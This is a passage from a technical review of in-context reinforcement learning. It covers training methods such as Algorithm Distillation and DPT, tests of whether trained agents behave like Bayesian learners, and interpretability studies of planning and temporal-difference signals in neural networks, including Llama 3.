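Both methods need data that is hard to obtain. Algorithm Distillation may require thousands of training runs. Laskin and colleagues found no improvement on new tasks after training on 18 or fewer. DPT needs optimal actions as labels, although performance fell little when Lee and colleagues used actions from agents they had trained. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that a transformer's ability to learn from its context can also fade as training continues and the model comes to rely on its weights instead.

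In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) created artificial learning histories using a demonstrator that knew the goal. They replaced each of its actions, with probability $\varepsilon$, by a random one, and lowered $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0 over each history. The histories looked like records of learning, although the demonstrator's policy never changed. Transformers trained on them still learned to find new goals.

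In another experiment, $\varepsilon$ stopped well above 0, so even the best play in the data was poor. The transformers outperformed it on unseen tasks:

| Environment | Best policy in the data | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key-to-Door | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

These results complicate claim (b), that the agent follows an identifiable procedure. The histories contained no reinforcement learning algorithm for the transformer to copy. To predict the next action, it had to infer where the demonstrator was heading and how much noise remained. A transformer trained on genuine learning histories might rely on similar inferences, so we can't determine which algorithm it runs just by knowing which one produced its data.

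The method works less well on some harder tasks. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ordinary Algorithm Distillation in Minigrid, a collection of small grid puzzles. On one type of maze, the average return was 0.15 with noise-generated histories and 0.93 with real learning histories. On a similar task with lava, the returns were 0.90 and 0.92. *Vintix* (2025) extended noise generation to continuous actions, such as motor commands, by blending the demonstrator's action with random noise in changing proportions.

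### Suboptimal records, preferences and values

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, trained a transformer on records of mediocre play by giving more weight to the better actions. The weight depends on the *advantage* $A(s,a)$, which measures how much more return an action brings than the recorded policy gets on average from the same state. Each action's term in the imitation loss is multiplied by

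$$w = \exp\left( A(s, a) / \eta \right),$$

where a smaller $\eta$ makes the preference for good actions stronger. With $\eta = 1$, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as an average one. The records don't state which task they came from, so two further transformers estimate the advantage from the context.

In Dark Room, this method initially did worse than DPT and Algorithm Distillation on new goals but overtook both within 40 episodes. Returns in the training data were less than 30 percent of the optimal return, but the data included good actions because they mixed random moves with moves by an optimal policy. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs records with reasonable rewards.

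Much of the same group went on to remove rewards from the network's data. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, used comparisons that state which of two actions is better. For a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$, training maximizes the sum of

$$\log \sigma\left( \beta \left[ \log P_\theta(a^+ \mid s, D) - \lambda \log P_\theta(a^- \mid s, D) \right] \right),$$

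where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\lambda < 1$ weakens the pressure against rejected actions. The context $D$ also contains comparisons instead of rewards. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach unseen targets, the resulting policy outperformed DPT, which had received both rewards and optimal actions. In Dark Room, DPT was generally better, though the two were level when the context was of high quality.

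A program, not a person, generated these comparisons from a hidden reward function, favouring the action with the higher advantage under optimal play. Each comparison was therefore a noisy hint about the optimal action. A second version of the method compares whole trajectories. It gives the network much less information per label, and its results were weaker.

Zhang and colleagues worked on the instability of Algorithm Distillation at test time. In Dark Room, they saw returns drop sharply after an unlucky episode and recover slowly. They interpret adaptation as something like a policy-gradient update, in which a few noisy returns can push the policy the wrong way, but they don't claim to have proved this. A simpler possibility is that the network has learned to play slightly better than its context, so it plays worse after a bad episode makes the context look like an earlier stage of learning.

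Their remedy is to have the transformer predict its expected return at every step and write the prediction into the context. The training target is the source agent's average return at that stage of its learning. This raised the average return on all six types of Minigrid task and made sudden drops less frequent on five. In one type, the share of episodes at least 5 percent worse than the one before fell from 4.9 percent to 0.2 percent. Returns fell when Zhang and colleagues froze the predictions in the context or set them to zero during testing, so the policy was using them.

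### How much of the learning came from the data

Algorithm Distillation and DPT are forms of the supervised pretraining that Lin and colleagues analysed. In both, researchers choose the behaviour that the network is trained to imitate, whereas in RL² the network learns its behaviour from reward.

Moeini and colleagues cite experiments in which the rate of improvement in the training histories directly influenced how quickly the trained agent improved. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, calls the distribution of histories the critical design variable.

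The experiments are good evidence for claim (a), because the agents improved at new tasks with frozen weights. They are weak evidence that varied tasks cause a learning procedure to emerge, because Algorithm Distillation was trained on demonstrations of improvement, and DPT was trained on optimal actions, from which a simple sampling rule produces exploration. Training still had to teach the network to infer the task from context, which would have been unnecessary if every training task had had the same goal.

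## Tests against exactly solved problems: are trained agents Bayesian?

In theory, a network trained to maximize return over whole trials should approach the Bayes-adaptive policy, while one trained to predict an informed expert's actions should approach posterior sampling. On small problems, researchers can calculate these policies and measure how close a trained network comes to them. The result depends on what they measure, because a network can earn as much reward as the theoretical policy and still make different choices or keep different information in memory.

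### Behaviour on fourteen solved tasks

Mikulik and colleagues compared LSTM networks with Bayesian solutions on 14 tasks. In ten of them, the network had to predict the next item in a random sequence, such as the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits. Each trial lasted 20 steps. The prediction networks learned from the probability they had assigned to the item that came up, and the bandit networks learned from reward alone.

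Bayes' rule gives the exact answer for the prediction tasks. For the bandits, Mikulik and colleagues used the Gittins index, with future rewards discounted by 5 percent per pull. This benchmark is very good but not quite exact, because the index is meant for endless games and explores slightly too much in a trial of 20 pulls.

The trained networks made predictions virtually indistinguishable from those of the ideal Bayesian agents and earned practically the same reward on the bandit tasks. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks on each task from different random initial weights. The ten behaved differently early in training, then converged on the same behaviour. Such convergence isn't guaranteed, since some of the networks that Lange and Sprekeler trained near their boundary never learned to explore.

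The evidence is stronger for the prediction tasks, where Mikulik and colleagues compared the probabilities themselves. In the bandit tasks, they compared only average reward, because several policies can be equally good. That comparison can't detect differences in choices that don't affect average reward.

### When one machine simulates another

Two agents can behave alike but compute their answers differently. To compare the computations, Mikulik and colleagues treated each agent as a *state machine*, with an internal state, a rule $g$ that turns an input and the current state into the next state, and a rule $f$ that produces the output. The LSTM's state is the set of numbers in its memory. The Bayesian agent's state is a sufficient statistic, such as a tally of heads and tails.

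Machine $M$ *simulates* machine $N$ if some translation $\phi$ turns every state of $N$ into a state of $M$ so that the two stay in step and give the same outputs:

$$\phi(g_N(x, s)) = g_M(x, \phi(s)), \qquad f_N(x, s) = f_M(x, \phi(s)).$$

If each machine can simulate the other, they are computationally equivalent.

Two machines can predict coin tosses equally well even if one counts heads and tails and the other stores the whole sequence. The counting machine can simulate the storing machine, because every stored sequence translates into one pair of counts, and the counts stay correct after each further toss. The storing machine can't simulate the counting machine. The counting machine has a single state for one head and one tail, but the storing machine has two, depending on which toss came first, and a translation can't map one state to both.

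Mikulik and colleagues had to learn the translation for their LSTMs from data. They fed the same inputs to the LSTM and the ideal agent and recorded both states at every step. In the bandits, the inputs were the trained LSTM's own pulls and rewards. An LSTM's state contained 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits, but the tally needs only two to four. They therefore compressed the LSTM's state to the size of the tally by keeping the directions in which it varied most, which retained 88 to 97 percent of the variation. They then trained a small separate network on 500 trials to translate one agent's state into the other's, and tested it on 500 more.

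They scored each translation by its state error and its output error. The state error is the squared distance between the translated state and the other agent's actual state. To measure the output error, they placed the translated state inside the other agent and checked whether that agent produced the same predictions or earned the same reward.

Translating from the LSTM to the ideal agent gave small errors of both kinds in almost every task, so the ideal agent could simulate the network. The output error was sometimes substantial in the opposite direction, which means the network couldn't always simulate the ideal agent.

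This is the same pattern as with the two coin machines. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTM stores more than the tally and may, for instance, end up in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. Training doesn't push the LSTM to discard the extra information. The method may also have added some error. When they placed a translated state inside the LSTM, they set everything outside the compressed part to its average value, and the network may use some of what they removed.

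### What an untrained network already contains

Mikulik and colleagues ran the same analysis on networks with random weights and found that training often did not reduce the state error, especially in the bandits. They attribute this to a *reservoir effect*, in which each history is likely to leave even an untrained LSTM in a distinct state. The translating network can then compute the counts itself. Wang, He and Jin later exploited this property of random recurrent networks.

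Training did reduce the output error. But for translations from the LSTM to the ideal agent, a low output error adds little to the comparison of behaviour. If a translator can recover the tally from the network's memory, and the network already acts like the ideal agent, then an ideal agent given that tally will act like the network. Translating from the ideal agent to the LSTM is the harder test, and the match there was weaker. The results are strong evidence that the networks act like Bayesian agents on these tasks, but much weaker evidence that they do so by updating a tally.

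*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation Under Partial Observability* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on a wider range of problems, including bandits whose odds change over time and a cart that has to find a hidden goal. Another was the Tiger problem, in which one door hides a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other hides a tiger with a penalty of 100. Before choosing a door, the agent can listen for an unreliable clue, for a penalty of 1.

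RL² came close to the optimal return on most of these problems, but its recurrent state again failed to match the ideal belief state in the translation from the ideal agent to the network. It fell well short of the optimal return on a Tiger problem with poor clues and a moving tiger, and on a version of Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit with less structured feedback. In the bandit, RL² learned to pull the informative arm first but, unlike the 2016 network, didn't use the information consistently.

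Kuo and colleagues then trained a version more like VariBAD, in which a recurrent encoder learns to predict the next observation and reward, and the policy receives only the encoder's output. Its internal states matched the ideal belief much better than those of an RL² agent with the same layer sizes. After both agents had trained on a moving-tiger problem with clues that were right 70 percent of the time, Kuo and colleagues raised the accuracy to 80 percent. On the changed problem, the predictive agent averaged a return of $-15.9$, close to optimal, and RL² averaged $-25.6$. RL² had already fallen short of the optimal return on the training problem, so its lower return on the new one doesn't show that it transferred less well.

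### Telling the agent which task it is in

Another approach is to replace the agent's memory with what it supposedly contains. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, suspected that an RL² agent carries a belief about the current task from one episode to the next. To test this, they built a comparison agent, RL¹, and wiped its memory between episodes. From the second episode on, every observation given to RL¹ included the task's identity. They reasoned that if RL¹ performed as well as RL² and in the same way, RL² must be carrying a belief about which task it is in.

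The comparison used two environments, each with only two tasks. In a ten-pull bandit, one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave nothing. In a corridor, the goal was at one end or the other, and the agent had two episodes to find it. The two agents matched closely in both environments, and their learning curves were similar. In the bandit, each guessed on the first pull and chose correctly on the other nine, for an average reward of 9.5. In the corridor, each searched during the first episode and walked directly to the goal in the second, and both averaged 15.5 steps to the goal.

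Alver and Precup conclude that the activations hold a belief about the task. They point out that RL¹ cannot run a learning algorithm across episodes because it has no memory between them. But the match shows only that knowing the task is enough to earn these returns. Any agent that acts optimally in the bandit averages 9.5, however it stores what it has learned. The rule of repeating a rewarded pull and otherwise switching also averages 9.5, and it needs no memory.

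The match is easy to achieve in these environments because one outcome reveals which task the agent is in. If the arms instead gave rewards with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, an agent told the task after its first pull would average 8.6 rewards over ten pulls. An exact Bayesian agent that was not told would average about 8.4, because the first few results leave some doubt about the task. Since the two designs would score differently, the experiment could show how an agent handles partial evidence.

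Updating a belief about the task from rewards and acting on it is itself a learning algorithm, in the broad sense that Beck and colleagues use. The more useful distinction is between recognizing tasks from training and learning new ones. Alver and Precup's experiment couldn't separate these because they trained and tested their agents on the same two tasks. They do cite failures that fit the recognition account, such as an RL² agent that was trained to run a simulated ant robot forwards and couldn't make it run backwards. But a general learning procedure that was too weak for the new task would also have failed.

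### Two conditions for posterior sampling

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, carried out a more demanding test in October 2026. They studied the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which in theory becomes a posterior sampler. Their definition covers more than Thompson sampling. An agent is a posterior sampler if there are a starting belief and a fixed decision rule $K$ such that, for every context $D$,

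$$\pi(a \mid D) = \sum_M b(M \mid D)\, K(a \mid M),$$

where $b(M \mid D)$ is the belief after seeing $D$. The rule $K$ may depend on the task but not on the context. If $K$ always picks the best arm for the task, the result is Thompson sampling.

The definition concerns only the agent's action probabilities, so Chen and colleagues could test whether an agent meets it without looking inside the network. They derived two conditions that any posterior sampler must meet in a bandit.

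A posterior sampler must give the same action probabilities in any two contexts with the same sufficient statistic. Take a two-armed bandit with payout rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, where arm A has paid once in two pulls and arm B has paid in its only pull. Thompson sampling chooses A with probability 0.30, whatever the order of the three pulls. A network that gives 0.30 for one order and 0.36 for another isn't a posterior sampler. If payouts are instead real numbers with a known amount of noise, payouts of 0.2 and 0.8 from an arm must have the same effect as two payouts of 0.5.

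**The martingale property.** An agent can't expect its own choice probabilities to drift in a particular direction. Return to the bandit in which the known arm pays with probability 0.55 and the other with an unknown probability $p$. At the start, Thompson sampling chooses the unknown arm with probability 0.45. If that arm pays on the next pull, the probability rises to 0.6975, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.2025. Both outcomes are equally likely from the agent's point of view, and their average is

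$$0.5 \times 0.6975 + 0.5 \times 0.2025 = 0.45 .$$

A pull of the known arm changes nothing. The general condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \pi(a \mid D_{n+m}) \mid D_n \right] = \pi(a \mid D_n),$$

where $D_n$ is a context of $n$ pulls and the agent's own predictions generate the next $m$ actions and rewards. If the probabilities after one further pull were 0.75 and 0.25, they would average 0.50, and the agent would have changed its mind on average without learning anything from the world.

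Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used this property to test language models. In their example, a drug trial has results for 50 of 100 patients, and a model generates the rest. Averaged over many sets of generated results, the model's prediction for the next patient should stay the same, because the generated results contain no new evidence. In simple artificial tests, models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 violated the property in some settings, with predictions drifting over longer continuations.

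### How far the transformers departed

Chen and colleagues trained small transformers on three kinds of bandit. The Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits had five arms and trials of 500 pulls. The linear bandit had ten arms and trials of 200 pulls, and its arms' average payouts depended on known features and two unknown numbers. To test the first condition, they drew 5,000 contexts and changed each one without changing its sufficient statistic. One change sorted the pulls from lowest reward to highest. The other, used only where rewards were continuous, replaced an arm's rewards with different numbers that had the same average.

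They then tested whether the average change in the action probabilities was zero. All 56 tests of DPT rejected this, across every kind of bandit and context length, whether the network or another policy had chosen the pulls. A $p$-value measures the strength of the evidence for a difference rather than its size, so the last column of this table gives the relative size implied by the $p$-value and the number of contexts. A value of 0.3 means that the average change is 0.3 times its typical variation between contexts, for the combination of arms where this ratio is largest.

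| Bandit | Weakest result ($p$) | Strongest result ($p$) | Implied average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $6 \times 10^{-108}$ | below $10^{-300}$ | 0.32 to more than 0.5 |
| Bernoulli | $5 \times 10^{-80}$ | $3 \times 10^{-209}$ | 0.27 to 0.44 |
| Linear | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6 \times 10^{-93}$ | 0.08 to 0.30 |

So the violations are certain but relatively modest, even where the $p$-values are extremely small. Converting these figures into percentage points of probability also requires knowing how much the changes vary.

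The altered contexts were also unusual. Sorting the rewards in a Bernoulli bandit puts every failure before every success, which almost never happens in a long training context with mixed results. The replacement rewards were spread nearly twice as widely as real ones. Neither oddity would affect exact Bayesian inference, so the tests show that DPT isn't exact, but they are weaker evidence of how accurate it is on ordinary histories.

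The martingale test needs a network that predicts rewards as well as actions, so Chen and colleagues built two variants. DPT′ predicts the optimal action and its reward. GDPT predicts the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling. Both variants failed every test of the first condition. DPT′ also failed all 80 martingale tests, and GDPT failed 78 of 80.

The results for DPT′ are less damaging than they look, because even a perfectly trained DPT′ with exact inference would fail. When it generates a continuation, it predicts an arm's reward assuming that arm is the best one, then treats that reward as the result of an ordinary pull. In the bandit with the known arm, whenever it chose the unknown arm it would generate a payout 77.5 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. After one generated pull, its probability of choosing the unknown arm would average 0.51, up from 0.45.

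GDPT avoids this problem because it learns from the rewards that actually followed each action. It passed twice, both times in Bernoulli bandits where it had collected the starting context itself. The violations in the other Bernoulli tests were tiny, at about 0.05 standard deviations for starting contexts of 50 pulls. The evidence of a violation was much stronger with starting contexts of 200 or more pulls, but by then an agent has usually settled on an arm and its probabilities hardly vary, so a very small drift can produce an extreme $p$-value. Each set of continuations also began from a single context, so the result may not be typical. Part of the drift may arise because both variants predict rewards with a bell curve, even when the only possible rewards are 0 and 1.

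Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the context couldn't affect their output. Both networks still failed when the rewards were replaced, and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests, so sensitivity to order was not the main cause of the failures.

Even so, some networks performed about as well as Thompson sampling. In Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, although its action probabilities remained measurably different on unaltered contexts. Regret is not very sensitive to such differences. If two arms have average rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, an agent that chooses the worse one 50 percent of the time instead of 30 percent loses only an extra 0.002 per pull on average.

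### Exact inference, optimal reward and posterior sampling

Mikulik and colleagues titled their paper *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, while Chen and colleagues concluded that DPT and its variants may not behave as Bayesian posterior samplers. These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because Bayes-optimal behavior and posterior sampling are different ideals. A Bayes-adaptive agent can infer everything exactly and still fail the martingale test. With two pulls left in the bandit with the known arm, it always tries the unknown arm. On the last pull, it chooses that arm only if the first pull gave a reward, which happens half the time. Its probability of choosing the unknown arm therefore falls from 1 to an average of 0.5. This drift occurs because information is worth less when fewer pulls remain.

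A network trained on reward can do better by departing from Thompson sampling. In 2016, Wang and colleagues found that their LSTM earned more reward than Thompson sampling on independent two-armed bandits, though less than the Gittins index. DPT and GDPT, however, are trained only to match their data, and the best possible match is Thompson sampling or something very close to it, so their violations show that training did not reach its optimum.

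The problems also differed in difficulty. Mikulik and colleagues used trials of 20 steps and at most two arms, while Chen and colleagues used up to ten arms and 500 pulls. Chen and colleagues used networks of only four layers and didn't report whether larger networks or longer training would shrink the violations.

Neither study's networks seem to rely only on counts of past events. Mikulik and colleagues suspected that their LSTMs hadn't fully learned to ignore the order of those events, and Chen and colleagues found that order changes what a transformer does. Both kinds of network come close to Bayesian answers where training pushed them to, on common histories and on choices that affect the loss. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes a similar pattern in research on transformers trained purely for prediction, which follow exact Bayesian predictors within the families of functions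 they trained on and depart from them outside those families.

For claim (b), this means that "Bayesian inference" describes well what these agents achieve on familiar tasks but is an unreliable guide to how they achieve it. Exact inference would treat equivalent histories alike even if they were unlike anything the agent had seen. A trained network has to learn which histories are equivalent, and the networks in these tests had not fully learned this.

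## Studies of the network's insides: what computation was learned

Mikulik and colleagues could compare a network's whole memory with that of an ideal agent because they knew the ideal agent in advance. For most tasks nobody knows the ideal agent, so researchers have to start from the network and find out what information it holds, which parts of its context affect a choice, and what happens when they interfere with it.

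### Four ways of looking inside

*Linear decoding*, also called probing, tests whether a quantity can be estimated from a weighted sum of the activations. To test whether a network tracks its position $x$, a researcher records the activation vector $h$ in many situations where $x$ is known, fits weights $w$ so that $w^\top h$ is close to $x$, and checks the fit in new situations. A good fit shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it. Even random recurrent networks hold a lot of decodable information.

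*Attribution* estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One version, *integrated gradients*, starts from a baseline input $x'$ with some information removed and moves in small steps to the real input $x$. Along the way it adds up the effect of each entry on the output $F$:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + u(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, du .$$

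Researchers can intervene directly on a transformer by *blocking attention*. Entries in its context can exchange information only through attention, so setting an attention weight to zero cuts the link between two entries. If the network still makes the same choice, it didn't need that link. Researchers can also cut all but a few links to see whether those few are enough.

A *sparse autoencoder* helps with large networks, where one concept is usually spread over many units and one unit takes part in many concepts. It is a second network that re-describes each activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few features $z$ from a long list. Training minimizes

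$$\lVert h - \tilde{h} \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1^2 ,$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the vector rebuilt from the features. The first term keeps the description accurate, and the second pushes most features to zero. Researchers can then switch off one feature, rebuild the activations without it, and let the original network carry on.

### Finding a goal in grids and trees

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) used the first three tools on a three-layer transformer. They trained it like the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, giving it a record of exploration followed by a query state, so the network never had to explore for itself.

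The tasks were either 5-by-5 grids with a hidden goal or mazes shaped like binary trees, up to seven layers deep, with the reward at the end of a branch. At each junction in a maze, the agent could move to the left child, the right child or the parent, or stay put. The network received each state as ten random numbers, with similar numbers for nearby states. These numbers were redrawn for every task, so the network couldn't recognize places from training and had to work out from the record how they connected.

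In new grids, the network performed near its maximum once the record contained a single reward, even from states at least six steps from the goal. In the trees, it needed a few rewards. Fang and Rajan compared the network with *Q-learning*, a temporal-difference method that learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. Q-learning did worse in the grids, even though they let it train on the same records until its estimates settled. One would expect this, because Q-learning starts each task from scratch.

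In the trees, Q-learning kept up with the transformer on states that the explorer had visited before finding the reward, but fell behind on states that appeared only after the last reward. The records of those states contain only moves away from the reward, so Q-learning can't pass the reward's value back to them. The transformer appears to have learned that moves can be undone.

The agent also took shortcuts. In two grid tests, Fang and Rajan showed it only a roundabout route to the goal, yet it took the shortest route in more than 60 percent of runs, compared with 2 percent for random choice. The shortcuts often went through cells that were missing from the record. From its behaviour alone, the agent would seem to be planning on an internal map.

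### Looking for values and for a planned route

A model-free learner would store values. A state $d$ moves from the goal has value $\gamma^d$ under the best policy, and Fang and Rajan tried to decode this value from the activations at the query state.

The decoder worked well in the trees only for $\gamma = 0.4$. At that setting the value drops to 0.06 three moves from the goal and to 0.004 six moves away, so it could guide an agent only near the reward, and a route through the maze can take 12 moves. Setting $\gamma = 0.8$ would leave usable differences further out, but the decoder explained at most 53 percent of the variance there.

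In the grids, the value was easy to decode, but a version based on straight-line distance was even easier. The agent can't move diagonally, so a value learned for its actions should depend on the number of moves. Fang and Rajan conclude that the network represents where things are, and that the apparent value is a by-product. This argument is weaker than the one for the trees, because a network could hold both kinds of information and decoding can't show which one it acts on.

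An agent that plans a route would have to look up the states between the query state and the goal. Attribution scores were high for records near the query state and near the goal, but close to zero for records in between. When Fang and Rajan blocked the query's attention to every record that involved a chosen intermediate state, one layer at a time, the network still chose correctly.

These tests cover only decision-time computation, which Fang and Rajan define as the computation in the query's own column of activations. They found that much of the computation happens before the query arrives, when the records attend to one another, and neither test would detect it.

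### The procedure in each task

For the grids, Fang and Rajan propose three steps:

1. The network joins up neighbouring transitions until each state has a position on a plane.
2. It calculates the angle from the query state to the goal.
3. It takes the action closest to that angle.

By the second layer, a decoder could recover the query state's position to within about one cell, along with the angle to the goal. For example, if the goal is three cells to the right and one up, the angle is 18 degrees above horizontal, and the network moves right. Blocking attention to records near the query or the goal hurt performance only in the second layer, so the network probably compares the two there. Records attended mostly to nearby places in the first layer and more widely in the second, as expected if the network builds the map from local pieces.

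This explains the shortcuts without assuming that the agent plans a route. In an open grid, an agent needs only a heading. If there were a wall across the middle, the same procedure would presumably send the agent straight into it.

The trees allow a different simplification. Only 6 of the 127 states in the full maze call for a left or right turn, namely the junctions on the path from the root to the reward. Almost everywhere else the best move is back to the parent. An agent that always did this would be right in about 95 percent of states, yet it would end up stuck at the root. The proposed procedure deals with the exceptions:

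1. Working back from the reward, the network tags the records of transitions that lie on the path between root and reward.
2. At a query state, it looks for tagged records that involve that state. If there are none, it moves to the parent.
3. If there are some, it reads the correct turn from them.

In a small tree, the root A has children B and C, and the reward is at F, the left child of C. After finding the reward, the explorer climbs from F to C and then to A, and the network tags the records of both moves. When the query is C, the network reverses the tagged move from F to C, so it goes left. B has no tagged record, so from there the network goes back to A.

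Several results fit this account. When the records contained no reward, the network moved to the parent from every state except the root. In the last layer, it needed only the records that involved the query state. Records on the path to the reward were enough, whichever direction the explorer had travelled, while records off the path made the network's choices worse. A decoder could predict from a record's activations whether the record lay on the path and which move would undo it. The path tags became decodable first for records close to the reward or very far from it, and later for those in between. Very distant records are easy to classify because nothing more than six moves from the reward can be on the path.

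Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. The network does not search when it chooses an action. But the tags spread backwards from the goal, much as in some planning algorithms, and the network stores the result for later. There is no sign that it compares alternatives, which claim (c) would require. In a tree it has none to compare, because only one route leads to the reward.

Fang and Rajan analysed the best of five training runs for each task. In the trees, the same pattern of attribution appeared in a six-layer network and in a network trained on states whose codes did not reflect spatial similarity. They contrast their result with earlier work that inferred model-based planning from behaviour, including Wang and colleagues' work on the two-step task. They allow that training might produce more conventional planning in other settings.

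### An agent that does form plans

Sokoban is probably such a setting. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined DRC, a recurrent agent they trained on many levels with a model-free method. DRC updates its memory three times before each move. The memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers.

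A Sokoban agent sees the whole board, so it has no hidden task to infer. Training on varied levels could still favour an agent that works out a solution to each level when it encounters it.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent's memory encoded, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Linear decoders recovered both far better from the memory than from the board itself. Across all the squares, the decoded directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the decoded plans became more accurate with each internal update.

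They then changed the plans. In specially built levels with a short and a long route, they added the decoder's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent solved the puzzle by the long route, with random directions of similar size for comparison:

| Layer changed | Agent's route | Same, random direction | Box's route | Same, random direction |
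|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

So the agent acts on these plans. Bush and colleagues call an agent a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. Their evidence is weakest for evaluation, where it consists of examples in which the agent starts on an obvious route, drops it when it turns out to be blocked, and finds another. The plans seem to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. This is much closer to claim (c) than anything in the grids and trees, although Bush and colleagues used the decoders to look for future moves and pushes, and didn't find a separate score by which the agent ranks its plans.

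*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines the same kind of network in more detail. Many of the network's channels, which each hold one number per square, directly represent the tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later. The paper then analyses the convolution kernels, the weights that carry activity between neighbouring squares, to work out how the planning algorithm runs. It also cites an earlier finding that DRC's solve rate rises by 4.7 percent if the network sees the first observation ten times before it moves.

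Differences between the tasks plausibly explain why one network learned a shortcut and the other something like a search. A single rule of thumb works on every open grid, and another works on every tree, however many of them are used in training. Sokoban levels differ in their walls, and mistakes can be permanent, so simple rules often fail. If this is right, the number of tasks matters less than whether they share a shortcut. But the networks also differ in training and architecture, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the tasks. DRC learned from reward and has extra internal steps and a memory shaped like the board, whereas the transformer copied optimal actions and must finish its computation in three layers. Bush and colleagues leave the roles of architecture and environment to future work.

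### Temporal-difference signals in a language model

These networks are much smaller than the systems people use every day, and they trained almost only on the tasks in question. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned to predict text, not to collect rewards.

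The first task was a simplified two-step game described in words. The model picks left or right and sees an apple or an orange, then picks again and receives points. The game is deterministic, and its rules stay the same for 30 episodes. Llama scored well above chance and often found the best policy, helped by seven initial episodes in which a random policy made the choices.

Demircan and colleagues fitted three models to the choices. Q-learning fitted best, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 (lower is better). A short-sighted version that ignores future rewards scored 2,864, and a rule of repeating past choices scored 5,745, worse than chance. Q-learning was only slightly better than the short-sighted version. Llama made 4,600 choices of its own, so Q-learning gave the actual choice at most about 3 percent more probability on average than the short-sighted version did.

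The researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of the model's 80 blocks and compared the features with the TD errors of the Q-learning model, which are calculated using the value of the best action in the next state. The best match, a feature in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with these errors, or about a third of their variance. It also jumped at the right moments when the researchers changed the rewards or the transitions halfway through. Some of the agreement could be luck, since this feature was the best match among thousands of candidates, so the interventions are more important evidence.

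Switching this one feature off made Llama earn fewer points and behave less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation did not worsen the fit to Q-learning, but this is a lenient control, because damage to any feature the model relies on in this game would make its choices more erratic and so worsen the fit. A more demanding comparison would switch off a feature that affects the choices just as much but tracks something else. Multiplying the feature by $-10$ gave more specific evidence, because features in later blocks then matched the Q-values and errors less closely. The later computation therefore seems to depend on the signal, although a change that large could also disrupt other things.

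In a second task, Llama had to predict the moves of a Q-learning agent in a 5-by-5 grid. It did better when the prompt contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones. As another control, Demircan and colleagues removed the rewards altogether. This made no difference while the agent was exploring but hurt predictions later, once the agent's moves depended on what it had learned. In this task, the researchers found features whose correlation with the error signal was at least 0.75. Switching off four of these features clearly worsened the predictions, while switching off four control features hardly did.

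The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 words, in which each word had four possible successors, and had to predict the next word. It was right 24.3 percent of the time, and the best achievable accuracy was 25 percent. Temporal-difference learning can also build a *successor representation*, a table of how often each state is likely to come up in the future, with later visits counting for less. Llama's features correlated more strongly with this table than with a plain table of next-word probabilities (0.62 and 0.49), and much more strongly with the corresponding error signal than with a measure of surprise (0.60 and 0.18). Switching off the feature that best matched the error signal reduced accuracy to 18.9 percent. Demircan and colleagues suggest that such signals help a model predict text because they capture structure over longer spans, which would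 explain how they could arise without training on reward.

For claim (b), this establishes one part of an algorithm, the error signal, but not the update of stored values that should follow. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't traced the circuit that computes the errors and updates the values, and that Llama's behaviour doesn't perfectly match Q-learning. Their autoencoders were also specific to each task, so nobody knows yet whether Llama uses one general error signal or a separate one for each game.

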